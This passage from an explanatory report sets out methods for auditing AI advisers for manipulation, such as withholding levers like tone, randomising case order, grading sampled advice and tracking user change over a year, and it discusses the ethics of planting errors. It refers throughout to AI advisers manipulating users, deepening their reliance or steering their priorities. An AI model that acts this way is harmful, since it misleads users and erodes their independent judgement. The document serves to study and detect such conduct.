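- the tone, explanation and any other lever in use
- whether the user opened a source, edited the advice, rejected it or followed it
- the correct answer, when somebody learned it, and how
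- when the operator asked for a rating, and what triggered the request

Where the cases have no natural order, as in a queue of images to review, the auditor can shuffle them for some users. If trust or reliance is higher with the operator's order than with a random one, and accuracy is the same, the operator's order accounts for some of that trust or reliance.

### Practical and ethical limits

Many outcomes become known late or never. Someone who turns down a mortgage, for example, never finds out how it would have gone. The auditor can instead check the parts of the advice that can be verified now, such as the fees, and have experts grade a random sample of the rest. The sample has to be random because complaints mostly reveal cases where the user noticed something wrong.

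Usually only the operator has the data needed to detect manipulation. Carroll and colleagues observe that outsiders can rarely study a system in use without its owner's permission, and that owners seldom give it when the findings could damage their reputation. Outsiders can open test accounts, which show what an adviser tells people but not how real people respond. They can also ask users to donate their logs, but people who volunteer may be more careful than most users.

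As a reasonable compromise, an outside auditor could choose the lever, the comparison and the measures in advance, while the operator runs the test and hands over anonymous results. The auditor would need a way to confirm that the operator had withheld the lever, such as test accounts in both groups. Publishing the plan beforehand would make it harder for the operator to drop an embarrassing result.

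The easiest way for an auditor to get enough wrong advice to study would be to plant it, but someone might act on it. Akbulut and colleagues avoided this by using invented funds and supplements, explaining the deception afterwards, and checking with a compulsory quiz that people had understood. An auditor can't do that with a real patient. For serious decisions, the audit should use only mistakes that the adviser makes anyway and that experts discover afterwards. Once anyone knows that advice is wrong, they have to correct it, even if that spoils the measurement. Planted mistakes are easier to defend in low-stakes settings where users have agreed to the practice and the correction comes immediately.

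Withholding a lever can also do harm. If a forced pause prevents medical errors, an audit that withholds it from some people leaves them worse off. The auditor should therefore set a rule in advance for stopping early, as researchers do in drug trials. It is harder to see what users would lose without a lever that the operator added only to increase sales.

Some effects also build up over months. A person may check a little less each week, or come to share an adviser's priorities, without any one conversation looking unusual. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations separately, so they couldn't follow individual users. In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, but they couldn't tell whether this came from a change in the models, in the users, or in which users left ratings.

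Comparing people with their earlier selves isn't enough to detect manipulation. As Carroll and colleagues note, people also change without being manipulated, and many of those changes are good for them. A small group of users who go a year without the adviser's warm tone would show how people change anyway. Some of them will leave during the year, perhaps because they miss that tone, so the auditor should try to follow up everyone who started.
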